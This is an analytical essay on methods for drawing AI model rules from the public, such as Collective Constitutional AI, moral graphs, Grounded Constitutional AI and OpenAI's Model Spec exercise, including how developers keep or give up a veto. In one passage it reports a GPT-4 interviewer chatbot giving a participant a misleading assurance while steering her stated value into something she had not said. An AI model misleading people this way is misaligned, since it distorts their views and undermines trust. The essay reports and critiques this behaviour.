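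"Pass" votes also lower the score because they don't count as agreement. If 60% of each group agree with a statement, 35% pass and only 5% disagree, it still scores 0.36. This puts statements about unfamiliar matters at a disadvantage, so organisers should report how many people disagreed as well as the score.

### From statements to a constitution

The team then merged similar statements so that repetition would not give an idea extra weight. Ten statements about objectivity became four, for example. Three people did the merging separately and discussed their differences. The team then rewrote each statement as an instruction for comparing answers, turning "AI should be respectful" into "Choose the response that is most respectful". The finished constitution has 75 principles.

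Huang and colleagues published a table of the merges, so readers can check them. One entry lists the principle about accepting people of different races, religions and ages next to two statements about asking users for clarification. This is presumably a copying error, but because of it the table does not show which public statements led to that principle.

About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's ruleset. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. This supports Bergman and colleagues' finding about impartiality, because the voters were a much larger sample and had not read any dialogues that hinted at prejudice. The support is not fully independent, since the team's own opening statements included one in favor of balance on controversial political issues, and both studies used the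 same Anthropic ruleset for comparison.

The main weakness of this method is that people vote most readily for vague statements. Under one principle, the model should choose the answer with "the most good qualities", and under others, the most acceptable or most worthwhile one. Few people would vote against these, but they give a developer little guidance. Participants did not see examples of model behaviour, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it.

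The method also leaves out questions that divide people. One statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither won support from both groups, so neither entered the constitution. The model the team trained on it therefore received no direct guidance on a conflict that users may well raise.

### Interviews and value cards

Klingefjord and colleagues wanted to record something more specific than a slogan and more useful for resolving conflicts than a vote. They asked 500 Americans how ChatGPT should respond to one of three messages. The messages came from the Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son refused to do homework, and someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used.

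A chatbot running on GPT-4 interviewed each participant about what they pay attention to when they make a choice of that kind. If someone answered with a rule, the chatbot asked what the rule was meant to protect. If that did not help, it asked for a personal story or asked about someone they admired. It then wrote a value card with a title, a one-sentence summary and a list of things to pay attention to. The participant could ask for changes.

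When a new card closely resembled an existing one, the system showed the participant the existing card and asked how well it represented what they cared about. This kept the number of cards manageable, and 95% of participants felt the shared card represented them well.

### Building the moral graph

The next step was to find out which values participants considered wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another in a given context if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other. This can happen because the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it against other concerns.

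For example, one card about the boy's homework was called "Inspiring Discipline" and another "Igniting Curiosity". GPT-4 wrote a story about a person who moves from the first value to the second after realising that both are meant to give a child a sense of achievement, and that curiosity does this better. Participants read three such stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the system added a link from the first card to the second. The cards and links make up the moral graph.

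The team identified the leading values with PageRank, a method designed to rank web pages by the links between them. Suppose most people who compare cards A and B consider A wiser, and most who compare A and D consider D wiser. A simple count might put A first because more people judged it. PageRank passes some of A's credit on to D, so D can come first with fewer direct votes.

The team hoped this would bring out the values of people with relevant experience. It found 60 conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. Their most common value, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank order as more votes came in, but fell slightly in a simple count. This is encouraging, but it involves a single value that appeared in 22% of those conversations.

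### What the trial found

The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a value card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 links. In the survey afterwards, 89.1% felt well represented by the process and 89% thought their value ended up in a fair position. About three-quarters said they had gained respect for the other participants.

The fairness figure covers less than it seems to, because participants judged the result from their own card and two neighbours, one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise. They could answer without seeing the other 82 values.

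For comparison, the team ran two Polis exercises with 300 Americans each, one of which used the same question about abortion. The moral graph scored higher on all the questions about legitimacy that the team considered relevant. But people may feel better represented because someone has asked them several questions about themselves, even if the interview produces no better rules. A fairer test would interview both groups and vary only how it combined their answers.

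### Does the interviewer shape the answers?

Klingefjord and colleagues published an interview that supports this concern. A participant wrote that the girl should not have an abortion because life is sacred to God and she would be committing murder. After several questions, the chatbot proposed a card, "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users follow their own religious beliefs.

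The participant accepted the card only for Christians, because encouraging people to follow other religions would violate her own. The chatbot told her that the card "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users". When she refused again, it asked her to consider only her own conversations with ChatGPT. She replied "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value.

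The card did not mention her belief that abortion is wrong or her condition that it should apply only to Christians. The chatbot's assurance was also misleading, because the chatbot had begun the interview by asking how ChatGPT should respond to questions like the girl's, and the card went into a graph meant for everyone. The winning value in that part of the graph was "Faith-anchored personal growth", which stresses a person's own relationship with their faith and their conscience.

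The researchers present this interview as a success because it found a personal value beneath an ideological statement. They report that participants who began with such statements felt just as well represented as the others. But an interviewer could produce the same result by steadily steering people towards positions nobody objects to. Organisers could check for this by showing the original answer and the finished card to people who share the participant's view and asking what the card leaves out.

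The stories raise a similar problem, because GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. A participant's "yes" may therefore be a judgement of the story more than of the values. Klingefjord and colleagues say they do not know how far a convincing story can sway people. Researchers could test this by writing a second story in which the person moves the opposite way, from curiosity to discipline, and showing each version to a random half of participants. If majorities approve of both changes, the link reflects the storytelling.

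### Are the values too general to act on?

A value card is more detailed than a word such as "autonomy", but a chatbot may still be unable to follow it. To follow the "Igniting Curiosity" card, ChatGPT would have to look for moments when the user's eyes light up, which it can't see in a text conversation. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that the best values for a person and for a language model may differ in some situations.

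One of the researchers' own tests suggests that the cards may be too general. Participants saw cards from all three scenarios and were asked which ones it would be wise to apply to the scenario they had chosen. They picked cards from their own scenario 38.2% of the time and cards from the others 38.3% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that the values apply to new situations. But if a card about homework suits a question about abortion as well as the cards written for that question do, it may give little guidance on either topic. The system had also selected cards similar to the participant's own, which would have reduced any difference.

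Organisers can test this by giving a card to several raters and asking them separately which of two replies follows it better. If the raters often disagree, a developer can't tell what the card requires. The test should include replies that reach different conclusions, such as one that discourages abortion and one that supports the girl's choice. Replies that differ only in tone would make the card look more useful than it is.

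### Letting a language model write the rules

Hand coding is too slow for the millions of comments that a widely used chatbot could collect. An earlier automated method, Inverse Constitutional AI, asked a language model to guess the principles behind people's choices between answers. But the same choice can have several explanations. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" The chatbot asks what this means in both answers, and the rater prefers the longer one, explaining that the shorter one seemed snarky and dismissive. A model given only the choice might conclude that the rater likes detail.

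Their method, Grounded Constitutional AI, uses people's stated reasons. It draws on two datasets, one in which raters explain their choices between answers and one in which people describe the principles they want AI to follow. It has four steps:

1. A language model rewrites each reason or description as one or more general principles.
2. Software groups principles with similar meanings.
3. A language model summarises the most typical principles in each group.
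4. The system scores the summaries and keeps the best ones from each dataset.

Scoring takes the place of the vote used in Polis. For a principle drawn from raters' choices, the score is the number of choices it predicts correctly, divided by the sum of 9 and the number of choices to which it is relevant. A principle that is right in 16 of 20 relevant cases scores 16/29, or 0.55. One that is right in 150 of 200 scores 150/209, or 0.72, although it is less accurate. Adding 9 guards against flukes, but it also works against principles for rare and serious situations, such as a user thinking about suicide.

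The second dataset is meant to supply such principles. Its score depends on how similar the principles in a group are, which Bell and colleagues use as a rough stand-in for consensus. But similar wording doesn't necessarily mean broad support, so three people who write nearly the same sentence could outrank 300 who express a shared concern in different ways.

The researchers produced two constitutions of ten principles each, one with this method and one with the earlier method. Of the 51 people who compared the two, 41 personally preferred the one from the new method, and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. Another 50 people rated the principles one at a time and showed no significant preference for those from either method, though they rated the earlier method's principles slightly higher on fairness.

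The comparison set a low standard because the older method's constitution was almost entirely about style, with principles such as using paragraphs and giving detailed answers. People may have preferred the other constitution because it mentioned bias and false information. The study also did not compare that constitution with rules that people had written from the same comments. Still, the contrast between the two surveys suggests that organisers should ask people to judge a complete ruleset as well as its separate rules. Voters in Collective Constitutional AI judged only separate statements.

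Bell and colleagues describe their constitutions as candidates that the affected people should discuss and ratify. They warn that the scores are not evidence of support, because nobody whose comments were used had seen the final principles. They also warn that the method is subject to any bias in the language models that rewrite and summarise the comments.

### Evidence of bias in automated extraction

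Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, found a bias of this kind when a model inferred people's values from conversation. Twenty people messaged a chatbot over a month and completed a questionnaire covering 19 values. A language model then predicted their answers from the conversations. Its predictions were moderately accurate, but it overestimated self-direction (thinking and acting independently) and underestimated tradition.

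Twenty people are too few to show how large this bias is in general. The model was also working from casual conversation, which is harder than summarising reasons that people have written down. But if the same bias affected the writing of rules, it would be serious, because it would weaken the views of religious and traditional participants even if the sample were balanced. The interview about abortion moved in this direction, from a religious prohibition towards personal conscience, though a single case can't show that model bias caused the shift.

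Participants may not notice such a bias. By the end of the study, 13 of the 20 were convinced that AI can understand human values. High satisfaction, like the 89.1% in the moral graph trial, is therefore weak evidence that the system recorded people's values accurately.

A better check is to have people code a random sample of the same remarks without seeing the model's output. If they label 30% of the remarks as appeals to tradition and the model labels 18%, the organiser can look up the remarks the model missed. The coders should include members of the communities concerned, since researchers may share the model's bias. Running two models from different companies also helps, but it can't replace human coding because both may make the same mistake.

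### Combining the methods

What happens to the participant's remark that abortion is murder depends on the method. A researcher coding by hand could write a rule that the chatbot should discourage abortion, and the same ruleset might also require neutrality. In a Polis vote, that rule would probably not get enough support from both opinion groups and would be left out. The interview turned the remark into a value that most people could accept but that no longer expressed her objection to abortion.

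For most exercises, it makes sense to draft rules from what people said, by hand or with a model whose work people have checked, and to keep the original remarks attached. The participants can then correct the drafts, and a larger representative sample can vote on them, with example replies shown so that voters know what they are approving. Interviews are most useful before the vote, for finding out what someone means by a word such as "respect".

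Organisers should also publish a separate list of rules that many people supported and many others opposed, with the level of support in each group. Developers still have to choose some behaviour in these cases, and the list lets the public see which choices they made without a consensus.

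## Training on the results and deciding how far they bind the developer

A developer can use a finished ruleset to train a model by having human raters or a language model compare answers according to the rules. The developer can also leave the model unchanged and supply the rules each time it answers.

Relying on human raters lets their own values influence the training again. Under one rule that Bergman and colleagues drew from their focus groups, the chatbot should give several perspectives on political issues but "clearly note if one side has a much stronger factual basis". Raters have to decide what counts as "much stronger", and people from different backgrounds may decide differently. Bergman and colleagues suggest adding participants' reasons to the raters' guidelines, which would at least show raters the purpose of the rule.

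A model can consult the rules when it answers, without being trained on them. In its Community Models project, the Collective Intelligence Project had a model check each question against a community's constitution, draft a reply, judge the draft by the constitution and revise it. A community can do this with an openly available model and change a rule whenever it likes. But every reply takes several steps, and on anything the constitution doesn't mention, the model still behaves as its developer trained it to.

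### The first model trained on a public constitution

Huang and colleagues had a language model make the comparisons. They trained one model on the 75 principles derived from the American public's votes and another on Anthropic's constitution at the time. Both models had the same initial training, settings, number of training steps and random seed, so any difference between them should come from the constitutions.

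For each comparison, the language model gets a randomly chosen principle and picks whichever of two answers fits it better. The developer then trains a reward model on these choices, as in RLHF.

Picking principles at random treats them all as equally important, although Huang and colleagues think people probably cared about some more than others. One alternative they mention is to keep all the statements and pick each in proportion to its group-aware consensus score. A statement with the top score of 0.96 would then have come up 24 times as often as one with the lowest score of 0.04, but only a third more often than one at the cut-off of 0.723.

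A randomly picked principle may also be irrelevant to the message. If a user asks for help with a burglary, a principle about accessibility for disabled people doesn't favour either answer. Both models trained on the same harmful messages. The team had not tailored these to the public's principles, and thinks doing so might have worked better. The public's principles also applied to only part of the training, since both models learned to be helpful from the same human comparisons.

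| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU), correct answers | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), correct answers | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harm, Elo score | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The new rules did not make the model worse at knowledge or mathematics. The other two scores are Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. American raters chatted with two models at once and picked the better reply at each turn, making 500 comparisons for each pair of models. A lead of d points gives an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). The 2-point lead on helpfulness therefore means winning 50.3% of the time, so the raters had no real preference.

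A lead of 22 points means winning 53% of the time, or about 266 comparisons in 500. It is unclear which model this favours, because the researchers call the score "harmfulness" in their table and "harmlessness" in their text. Either way, the gap is small and only just statistically significant.

The largest reported benefit was on BBQ, a test of social bias. Its questions ask for information that the text doesn't give, such as which of two men, one old and one young, was bad with phones. A biased model picks the old man instead of answering that it can't tell. The public model scored as less biased in all nine categories, with the largest improvement for disability, which the public constitution mentions and Anthropic's doesn't.

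The nine-out-of-nine result is weaker evidence than it looks because all nine scores come from the same pair of models. Huang's team trained only one model on each constitution, and a second pair with a different random seed would have shown how much the scores vary by chance. The public model may also have been generally more likely to say that it couldn't answer, which is the right response on this test but would be less welcome when a user asks a chatbot for advice.

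A test of political opinions gives some support to this explanation. It compares a model's answers with those of Americans from "very conservative" to "very liberal". The public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to those of every group, which the researchers attribute to the fact that it declined to give an opinion more often. The lower similarity is a failure only if people wanted a chatbot that shares their opinions, and the American participants had mostly asked for an impartial one.

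### Whether the model follows the public's rules

None of these tests measures whether the model does what the public asked, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. They offer some examples as preliminary evidence. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. Asked whether to legalise murder, the public model argued against it, while the other was more evasive.

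These differences fit the two constitutions. But two of the researchers wrote the prompts to bring out differences, so the examples can't show how often the models differ in ordinary use. The team also showed both models a principle from the public constitution about giving information only with high confidence. The public model agreed with it, though a model can endorse such a rule and still state falsehoods confidently. The other model said it didn't hold principles in that sense.

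A direct test would be to write messages for which each principle matters and ask people who don't know which model is which to choose the reply that follows the principle better. With 20 messages for a principle, the public model would need to win at least 15 comparisons for the result to be statistically significant. If the constitutions made no difference, the public model would still reach 15 wins on one or two of the 75 principles by chance. Some of the judges should be people who voted on the principles, since they know best what they meant by them.

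Developers have begun to run tests of this kind on their own documents. *SpecEval* (2025) addresses how to measure whether models follow the specifications their developers publish. In March 2026, OpenAI released test scenarios that cover as many statements in its Model Spec as possible, with a few examples for each. It reports that newer models comply better, though a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by rules written after their release. The same kind of test would work for a public constitution.

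### Comparing a company's rules with people's choices

OpenAI's 2025 exercise looked for places where the public disagreed with the company's existing rules, the Model Spec. Participants ranked answers without reading the Spec, so OpenAI had a language model, the Model Spec Ranker, rank the same answers according to it. OpenAI reports that participants agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time when it ran on GPT-5 Thinking. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

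The 80% figure is hard to interpret. If it counts pairs of answers, guessing would produce 50%. More importantly, the ranker had earlier been trained on data about human preferences, so it may have agreed with participants because it had learned what people like, whatever the Spec said. OpenAI acknowledges that this training probably influenced the rankings. Running the ranker again without the Spec, or with a few of its rules reversed, would test this. If agreement stayed near 80%, the figure would be weak evidence about the Spec.

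OpenAI then tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes. In the first, a language model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought the ranker closer to participants' choices. Processing conversations in large batches and one at a time produced many of the same proposals. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a language model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them.

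The researcher noticed things that the automated process missed. For one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated process can handle hundreds of thousands of rankings, too many for one person to read, but its results depend on how the ranker interprets the Spec, and a different ranker might favour different changes. OpenAI did not take the final proposals from either process back to the participants.

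### What OpenAI adopted and refused

OpenAI staff reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against safety policy, product changes already under way and practical limits. OpenAI separates clarifications, where people wanted what the Spec already intended, from changes of principle. It also warns that public input is less likely to change rules with higher authority, the highest being those that users and businesses can't override.

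OpenAI accepted some changes, including one that clarified which political discussion the Spec allows. There was substantial support among participants for loosening the limits on political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. It put off a decision on erotica for consenting adults until it had done more research and product work.

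The reason for the first refusal is sound, because the exercise never asked participants to consider political targeting on that scale. But organisers can correct that fault by explaining the risk and asking again. If participants still want the looser rule and the company still refuses, it is overruling an informed view.

Both decisions also fall in areas where the public's views differed most from the Spec. Public input could change little where people already agreed with the company, so the exercise tested public influence only in the disputed areas. In those areas, the company kept control of two of the most prominent questions.

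Public input had influenced the document before. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. The company says early findings led to some changes but concedes that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

### Scoring models by participants' own criteria

The same exercise produced a dataset called CoVal, which can show why people preferred an answer. Hitzig and colleagues turned the criteria that participants rated or wrote into a rubric for each prompt. The full version has about 15,000 criteria, some of which contradict each other. For a question about polygyny in Senegal, one criterion is that the answer should contain no moral or religious commentary, and another is that it should give the Islamic context. A shorter version keeps up to four popular and compatible criteria per prompt.

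In the full version, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A ready-made criterion that 16 participants give an average rating of 5 has a weight of 5 × 2 = 10. A criterion that one participant wrote and rated 10 has the same weight, 10 × 1 = 10. This keeps a minority's concern from disappearing, but it also gives one person with strong feelings as much weight as 16 with moderate ones. The total is then divided by the highest score an answer could achieve.

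To test the rubrics, Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people, 685 earlier participants and 297 new ones, rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. Combining many rankings cancels out some individual quirks, so the rubrics predict a group's order of preference better than they predict one person's choice.

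Hitzig and colleagues also scored several versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. Models that reason at length before answering met more of the criteria than the ordinary chat versions. A version of GPT-5 that complied more often with harmful requests scored lowest. People can use the rubrics to see where the differences come from and challenge them. In one prompt, a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". GPT-5's chat version lost points because it neither encouraged the parent to express unconditional love nor provided a short script.

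The same prompt shows a problem with rubrics that keep only the dominant view. One of the rubric's four criteria requires a neutral tone without personal opinions, while another requires the chatbot to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. A parent with traditional religious beliefs would be unlikely to consider that affirmation neutral. The chat version got full marks on the second criterion, although its reply mainly urged kindness and left a blank for the family's own belief. People need to check both the choice of criteria and the marking.

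CoVal has so far been a way to measure models, but a developer could also use the scores as a reward in training. The model might then learn to meet the criteria even when that makes its answer worse. Hitzig and colleagues note that a reply meeting every criterion in the full rubric for a question about universal basic income would be too long.

### Side effects on other values

A model that learns the intended value may also change in unintended ways. *Value Alignment Tax* (Chen and Shen, 2026) measures how pushing a model towards or away from one value affects its other values. It uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security, tradition, power and hedonism. Its dataset has 29,568 items, each pairing a social situation with an action that expresses or violates a value. The model rates the actions from 1 to 5 before and after the intervention.

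The simplest measure of a side effect is the average change in another value divided by the change in the target. If training raises a model's support for security by 0.20 and lowers its support for self-direction by 0.05, the side effect is −0.25. Chen and Shen's main measure, the "tax", instead captures how strongly the changes in different values rise and fall together across situations, whether or not anyone would object to the changes.

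Researchers tried to steer four models toward a target value by putting two, four or eight examples in the instructions. Similar gains on the target value could come with different amounts of change in other values. Conformity, tradition and security were often among the values most closely linked to the others. In GPT-4o-mini, attempts to steer the value of stimulation had the opposite of the intended effect.

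However, the values changed together only weakly. Reported tax scores for these tests range from 0.09 to 0.15. The published formula would give a score of at least 1 if it included each value's perfect correlation with itself, so the researchers presumably left out these self-correlations. If they otherwise followed the formula, a score of 0.12 corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.04 between the changes in two values. This small average can still hide a large effect on one pair of values.

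Chen and Shen also trained just one of the four models, a small version of Qwen, to reduce its support for power. They either had it imitate good answers or trained it directly on preferences between answers. They write that imitation achieved the larger gains, but their figures show the reverse. The best result from imitation was 0.03, with four of its six checkpoints moving in the wrong direction, while preference training reached 0.125. Imitation had the lower tax overall, but it also barely changed the model's support for power.

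The study is therefore limited evidence about how training on a public ruleset would turn out, but it does show why developers should test values they did not mean to change. For example, if participants ask for more respect for users' independence, the developer should check whether the model has also become less willing to explain a religious tradition sympathetically.

### Whether the training carries over to new situations

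A model may also learn to apply a value only in situations like those it trained on. OpenAI has had this problem with its own Model Spec and says that existing techniques help but do not fully solve it.

If a developer trains a model on scenarios that participants have judged and then tests it on similar ones, a high score may mean only that the model has learned those cases. The developer should keep some scenarios out of the training and include situations of a different kind in the test. It could also find out whether participants' reasons help by training one model on their ratings alone and another on the ratings and reasons, then comparing the two in unfamiliar situations. A developer that promises to adopt a public ruleset should also promise to publish the results of such tests.

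### When public rules conflict with law, rights or safety

Even if training worked perfectly, someone would have to decide what to do about rules that a developer should not follow. Bergman and colleagues faced this problem in the second expert review of their ruleset. The review covered safety, law and human rights, but did not change the published rules. They report that it revealed tensions, and they accept that people's preferences are not always ethical. They think deferring to experts is less participatory but may be a necessary correction.

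Law, human rights and safety justify different kinds of correction. A developer can't follow a rule that would make it break the law, but laws differ between countries, so a legal objection in one country doesn't justify dropping the rule everywhere. Human rights protect people whom a majority might vote against. For example, most participants might want a chatbot to tell parents whenever a teenager asks about contraception, but the teenager's right to privacy doesn't depend on how many adults support it.

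Safety is the hardest of the three, because the developer often has evidence that participants lack and also has a commercial interest in the decision. The developer may know that a harmless-looking answer helps people build weapons, but it may also call a threat to its reputation a safety problem. One of the three goals in OpenAI's Model Spec is to maintain the company's "license to operate", which could cover either concern.

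Developers can make such decisions easier to examine by keeping one document that records what the public asked for and another that records each correction, who made it and why. If experts edit the public's text directly, outsiders can't tell a correction required by law from one that suits the company.

### Participation or market research?

Some critics object to the developer's veto itself. Moats and Ganguly report that Marci Harris of the civic technology organisation POPVOX argued that an exercise with nothing at stake is merely "market research". They apply this criticism to OpenAI's 2023 programme, which funded ten teams. OpenAI had said the results would not be binding for now, and its call for proposals cited work on "participation washing", the use of token consultation to hold off real regulation.

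Most of the teams that Moats and Ganguly spoke to were happy with the programme, and none reported that OpenAI had tried to steer them. But many felt that the company wasn't very interested in the results, and some suspected that it already had a plan. These impressions come from about half the teams, and OpenAI did not reply to the researchers' questions. The company did later invite some of the teams to work with it.

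OpenAI's 2025 exercise, which came out a few months after their article, answers part of the criticism. The company published the data, changed its rules in response and admitted rejecting some proposals. Companies doing market research don't usually publish their customers' objections. But OpenAI still chose the questions, interpreted the answers and decided which ones to act on.

This doesn't address Moats and Ganguly's broader complaint that participants in most of these projects could influence how a model behaves but had no say over its training data, its ownership or whether to use one at all. Ubuntu-AI was an exception, since it designed an image generator that would credit and pay the African artists whose work it used. Two other teams, Recursive Public and Common Ground, thought public input might be more useful for government regulation than for a company's self-regulation. A government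 could make the results binding on a developer that would never commit to them voluntarily.

### Reasons for keeping a veto

Developers have good reasons not to promise to adopt whatever an exercise produces. A sample of 1,000 volunteers can be several percentage points off, and a different set of scenarios might have led to different rules. Huang and colleagues avoid claiming that their participants' input represents the will of the American public. OpenAI says that larger changes need more deliberation and expert advice.

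Most of these reasons concern the quality of the evidence, so they weaken as the methods improve. A company that cites a small sample when refusing a proposal should say how large a sample would be enough. Otherwise it can run exercises indefinitely and find a flaw whenever it dislikes the result.

### Arrangements between advice and a binding vote

A developer can give up part of its veto without giving up all of it.

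| Arrangement | What the developer promises | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to answer | To publish a reply to every recommendation by a set date, with reasons | The replies are vague or repeat a stock phrase |
| Limited grounds for refusal | To adopt a rule unless it conflicts with law, human rights or documented safety evidence | The company stretches "safety" to cover its reputation |
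| Outside review | To reconsider a refusal if an independent panel objects | The panel depends on the company for its members or information |
| Binding vote on some defaults | To adopt the result on questions named in advance | The company names only trivial questions |

Even a duty to answer, the least demanding option, would improve on current practice. When OpenAI deferred the question of erotica, for example, it would have had to give a date and say what the further research needed to show. The company should reply to the participants as well as the public, because the participants can tell whether it has understood them. A duty to answer would let people see a pattern of refusals, though it wouldn't force a company to change anything.

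Binding votes suit the defaults in documents such as the Model Spec, because users and businesses can change a default they dislike. A mistake in a default therefore does less damage than one in a rule against helping with weapons. The developer should set the required level of support in advance, high enough to allow for errors in the sample. It could promise to adopt any default that two-thirds of each opinion group still support after hearing the main objections.

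For personal chatbots, even a binding vote may matter less than organisers expect. The Collective Intelligence Project describes three groups in detail, including Sri Lankan journalists and people returning from long prison sentences. All three finished a constitution and got a model that followed it, but few of them went on using it much. The organisation concludes that people can already tell an ordinary chatbot what they want, and that shared rules are more useful where they can't, such as in a school district's AI tutor or a hospital's system for deciding which patients to treat first. The school district or hospital could bind itself to the public's rules and make meeting them a condition of the developer's contract.

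## Designing a test of transfer across cultures

The developer of a general-purpose chatbot sells the same model in many countries. If the model's rules came from Americans, a user in Nairobi may reasonably ask whether her values count. The question of whether values transfer across cultures combines four questions, and each needs its own test.

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Does the procedure work elsewhere? | Repeat the recruitment, discussion and drafting in another country, and check whether people speak freely and recognise the resulting rules as theirs |
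| Do other populations produce the same rules? | Have groups in each country draft rules without seeing anyone else's, then compare the rulesets |
| Do they endorse the first population's rules? | Ask a representative sample in each country to judge the rules without saying where they came from |
| Does a model trained on those rules serve them? | Have people compare its replies with those of a model trained on their own country's rules, without knowing which is which |

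Passing one test doesn't imply passing another. A procedure can work in two countries and still produce different rules. For example, groups in both countries might speak freely and approve the rules drawn from their remarks, but one set of rules has the chatbot help a woman find an abortion clinic and the other forbids it. People also endorse rules they would not have thought of. A group with no blind members may never mention screen readers, but all of them may approve a rule about accessibility.

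Two groups can agree on the wording of a rule but disagree about what it means. Both may write "The chatbot should be respectful", one meaning that it shouldn't swear and the other that it shouldn't contradict a user's parents. A model trained on the first group's examples could then offend the second. People may also endorse all of a model's rules but be disappointed with it because it writes poor Swahili, or reject one of its rules but be pleased with it because that rule rarely affects their conversations.

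### Why a pooled figure misleads

Suppose a survey with equal samples in three countries finds that 80% of participants endorse a ruleset. The national figures could be 92%, 90% and 58%. A developer who saw only the average would not know that 42% of participants in the third country did not endorse it. The average also depends on how many participants come from each country. With the same national figures, it would be 83% if half the participants came from the first country and a quarter from each of the others, and about 75% if half came from the third.

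Multiplying the three shares, as in group-aware consensus, gives 0.48, low enough to suggest a problem. Taking the cube root, which allows comparison with exercises that have a different number of groups, raises the score to 0.78 and makes the problem harder to see. Organisers should therefore publish every country's figure and draw attention to the lowest. They should do the same within countries, since a national figure of 58% could mean 85% in the cities and 31% in an equally large rural population.

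Organisers also have to decide whether to ask participants for their own views or for what they think their community expects. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), Yao, Hwang and colleagues asked more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore for both, and the two sets of answers were similar but not the same. A woman might want a chatbot to explain contraception while believing that her neighbours would want it to refuse. Her own view is the one to count as endorsement, because her guess about the neighbours may reflect a stereotype or a norm that many of them have privately given up.

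### Does the question measure the same thing?

Comparing 92% with 58% makes sense only if the question meant the same thing in both countries. Researchers call this property measurement invariance, and they test it by asking several questions about each value. The usual model treats a person's answer to each question as:

answer = intercept + loading × strength of the value + error

The loading is how much the answer rises as the person holds the value more strongly. The intercept is the answer expected from someone at a fixed reference level of the value. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2014) describes three levels of invariance, each of which permits more kinds of comparison between groups than the one before.

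| Level | What is the same in every country | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The structure: which questions belong to which value | Whether people organise the values in the same way |
| Metric | The structure and the loadings | Relationships, such as whether respect for tradition rises with age equally steeply |
| Scalar | The structure, loadings and intercepts | Average scores |

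Suppose a survey measures respect for family authority with several questions, one of which is whether a chatbot should tell a sick user to consult relatives before choosing a treatment. In a country where relatives usually pay the hospital bill, people may agree for that reason, regardless of how much they respect family authority. The question then has a higher intercept there, and the country's average score overstates that respect.

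A question can also measure a value in one culture but not in another. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) cites research in which Turkish people valued equality as much as other Europeans did. But in Turkey, people who valued equality more were slightly less supportive of gender equality, while in most other European countries they were more supportive. A question about gender equality would therefore be a poor measure of how much people in Turkey value equality in general.

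To test for invariance, analysts fit the model repeatedly, each time forcing more of its parameters to be equal across countries, and measure how much the fit worsens. A common measure is the comparative fit index (CFI), on which 1 is the best score. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) requires the CFI to fall by less than 0.02 when the loadings are made equal and by less than 0.01 when the intercepts are. It also sets limits on two other measures.

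*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) applied such tests to support for military AI in nine countries. With a single score for support, the index fell from 0.982 to 0.980 when the loadings were set equal across countries, then to 0.965 when the intercepts were too. Researchers can therefore compare how support relates to other variables across countries, but should be cautious about comparing average support. With separate scores for lethal and non-lethal uses, the second fall was only 0.009. Splitting a broad value into narrower ones can make averages easier to compare.

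Value questionnaires often fail tests of whether intercepts are equal across countries. In eight countries, only 10 of the 19 values that Cieciuch and colleagues studied passed a strict test, but all 19 passed a newer test that tolerates small differences between countries. The newer test is less likely to reject a usable questionnaire over a trivial difference, but organisers who rely on it should state how large a difference they allowed.

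These tests all need several questions per value, so they don't work on a single vote for or against one rule. For a single rule, organisers can ask some participants in each country to explain the rule in their own words and to say which of two replies follows it.

### Countries that avoid the ends of the scale

People also differ in how they use a rating scale. Suppose that in each of two countries, 70% of people strongly approve of a reply and 30% mildly disapprove, and everyone rates it from 1 to 7. In country A, the strong approvers choose 7. In country B, where people avoid extreme answers, they choose 6. The people who mildly disapprove choose 3 in both countries.

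Country A: 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 3 = 5.8

Country B: 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 3 = 5.1

The averages differ by 0.7 points even though opinion is identical. The distortion is greatest when opinion is lopsided. If strong approval and strong disapproval were equally common, avoiding both ends of the scale would leave the average unchanged.

Such differences can produce a false finding. In *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons* (2024), Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser reanalysed a 45-country study that had reported that experiences of love became more intense with economic development up to a point, then less intense. Once they allowed for national differences in extreme answering, the curve weakened and they could no longer distinguish it from no curve.

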